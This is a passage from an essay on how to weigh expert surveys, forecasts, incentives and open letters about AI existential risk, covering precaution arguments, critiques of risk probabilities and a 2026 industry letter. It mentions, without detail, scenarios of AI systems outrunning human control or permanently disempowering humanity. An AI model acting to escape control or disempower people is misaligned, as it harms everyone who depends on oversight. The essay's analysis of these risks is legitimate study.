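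Supporters of precaution argue that preparing too late for transformative AI would do far more harm than preparing too early. Field warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, and compares it to scepticism about climate science, which delayed governments' response. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared early will still have gained technical experts and the ability to test AI systems. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The RAND team considers it unworkable to wait for AI experts to agree, because they may go on disagreeing until events settle the matter.

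The argument is strongest for cheap measures. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth. If the risk is 5%, the measure removes half a percentage point, so it is worth taking if it costs less than 0.5% of the damage a catastrophe would do. If the risk is 0.38%, the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, the limit falls to 0.038%. Testing the most powerful models might be worthwhile at either level of risk, but a long halt to AI development might be worthwhile only at 5%.

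Opponents reply that precaution also has harms, which are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear. Sarma and colleagues say that rules can favour large companies over new ones, obstruct open-source development, weaken defensive uses of AI, and discourage research whose benefits nobody will then see. They also warn that an appeal to unequal losses can justify almost any amount of spending. If extinction counts as an unlimited loss, every measure that might reduce its probability is justified, however expensive, and the calculation no longer helps anyone choose.

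This reply limits what precaution can justify but does not rule precaution out. People can also agree on action even if they disagree about how good or bad AI will be. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic about AI than the American public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

### Whether the probabilities have a sound basis

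Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on these probabilities. An insurer can justify a probability by counting accidents among similar drivers. Scientists can estimate the probability of a large asteroid impact from physics and records of smaller impacts. There are no similar past events to count for extinction caused by AI, and no tested theory to calculate from, so forecasters rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

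These judgements vary widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

A track record cannot show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, ten thousand times too high. Yet it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart confidently by their Brier scores. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on everyday questions and still overestimate the risk of rare disasters.

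Pooling the answers doesn't solve the problem if most forecasters share the same bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they do. People often become AI researchers because they believe that AI can change the world, which also gives them reason to fear that the change could be terrible. Worry about extinction may similarly draw people into forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that "a forecaster said 10%" is not a reason that a sceptic has to accept. They don't object to forecasts of benchmarks or economic effects, but they call surveys that merely add up researchers' answers "misinformative".

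Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of false precision is convincing, but their alternative also depends on unproven estimates. Their claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk is itself an unquantified judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event. A reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit freedom, and they therefore set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. Their burden-of-proof principle is a defensible one for government, but it provides no evidence that the risk is small.

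They also say that if any estimates deserve weight, they are those of trained forecasters, not AI experts. But superforecasters have since done worse than domain experts on the tournament's questions about AI benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether AI knowledge or forecasting skill matters more for predicting AGI.

The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Sarma and colleagues want investments that are worthwhile no matter when transformative AI arrives. Both would accept the government hiring experts and monitoring what AI can do. They mostly disagree about expensive or restrictive measures, which only a high estimate of the risk could justify.

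### What each group has to gain

The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence outsiders can use to decide which experts to trust: their arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. A survey mainly shows how many experts agree. Everyone involved in this debate has interests, and these matter more than usual because track records are still limited.

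Staff at AI companies have salaries, shares and reputations that depend on AI's success. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending most on AI often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending isn't independent evidence for the forecasts. Company staff know things that outsiders don't, but first-hand experience can mislead. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since, but people may still be poor judges of how much AI helps them.

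Scepticism protects academics' reputations among their colleagues, and a professor who can't afford to train large models has a reason to hope that progress will come from other methods. Safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in AI safety circles, a high estimate of the risk has become a way to show commitment. Well-known critics of those circles, including Narayanan and Kapoor, also have public positions to defend.

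An incentive to make a claim can weaken it as evidence without making it false. Suppose a company researcher's colleagues and investors like to hear that AGI is near, so she has a 90% chance of predicting it if it is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Her prediction should multiply a listener's odds that AGI is near by only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. If an academic has a 40% chance of making the same prediction if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false, his prediction should multiply the odds by four. Her doubt, however, would be stronger evidence than his, because it should divide the odds by 2 (0.2 / 0.1) and his by only 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6).

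A claim therefore deserves the most weight when the speaker's position gives them the least reason to make it. Warnings from AI companies are hard to judge this way, because a company that calls its product dangerous may be inviting regulation that will cost it money, but it may also be advertising the product's power or hoping for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

### Surveys as evidence about the field

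Michael and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by claiming less. They describe their results as "descriptive, not prescriptive" and say that a majority vote can't resolve the issues. The results can show which premises a writer may take for granted. An author who treats a disputed premise as settled may write only for people who share it, while one who wrongly thinks a view is unpopular may spend pages defending it to readers who already hold it. In 2022, for example, a researcher who argued that the field should learn more from neighbouring sciences had little need to defend that view.

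For this purpose, the survey only needs to measure accurately what researchers believe, whether or not they are good forecasters. The best objection is that it may not do even that, because so few of the target group replied and opinions may have changed since.

Descriptions of expert opinion also easily turn into recommendations. O'Donovan and colleagues went from counting researchers' worries to advising policymakers to concentrate on present harms. That may be good advice, but the count can't establish it without evidence about how likely and how severe each harm is.

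### What an open letter shows

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

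The letter shows that some of the people building the most advanced systems support this request, including some of the most senior. It doesn't show how common that support is, because it doesn't say how many staff could have signed. The signatories would make up about 12% of 10,000 eligible staff, but only about 3% of 40,000. Even the true percentage would be hard to interpret, because the letter gave people no way to record disagreement. Someone who didn't sign may have opposed the request, feared for their job, or never seen the letter.

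Signatures are also less independent than survey answers. An employee may sign to please a chief executive who has signed, or because the whole team has. But signing in public is riskier than ticking a box in private, so a signature can be better evidence that a person is willing to act.

A public list can also change what people believe about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. An engineer who privately worried about the pace of research, but assumed her colleagues did not, can now see more than a thousand names. A published survey could also correct her mistake, but she could not use it to find people to talk to.

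Researchers can turn a letter into a survey by asking a sample of people whether they agree with it. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares report that pollsters later put the same sentence to American voters and Harvard undergraduates. The voters were much more likely than the students to agree, a difference that a list of signatures could not have shown. An independent team could do the same with *Pacing the Frontier* by asking a random sample of company staff whether they agree with it, without giving their names to their employers.

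### A headline, a policy argument and a dismissal

An accurate headline about the 2023 AI Impacts survey would be "Many AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster". It is vaguer than "Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity", but it would still be true if the survey question were worded differently. The "half" headline has some basis, since 47% of those who answered one question gave a probability of 10% *or more*. But that question also covered permanent disempowerment, the share was lower when the team asked in a different way, and most of the researchers invited did not take part.

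Any headline that divides researchers into two sides also leaves out those who expect both great benefits and great harm. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues in which this was the largest group, at 41%. Only 21% were simply positive and 10% sceptical.

The survey's median risk estimate of 5% is a reason for governments to examine the danger and plan for it, but it doesn't establish that they must restrict AI. The estimate also depends on the choice of method, since the mean, which gives every respondent's probability equal weight, was as high as 16.2%. More importantly, no survey of risk measures how much a particular restriction would reduce it, and a restriction that achieves nothing isn't worth imposing at any level of risk. A policy that looks sensible at both 0.4% and 16% doesn't need the survey to justify it, and the survey is too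 weak to justify one that looks sensible only at 16%.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss the danger as a fringe concern because only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Surveys are the right evidence for whether a field considers a concern fringe, and they count against that description. More than a third of the Metasurvey's respondents thought an AI catastrophe plausible, and most of Field's wanted technical researchers to be concerned about such risks. These answers don't show that a catastrophe is likely, but a critic who rejects the idea must answer the arguments for it, because she can't truthfully say that hardly any researchers take it seriously.
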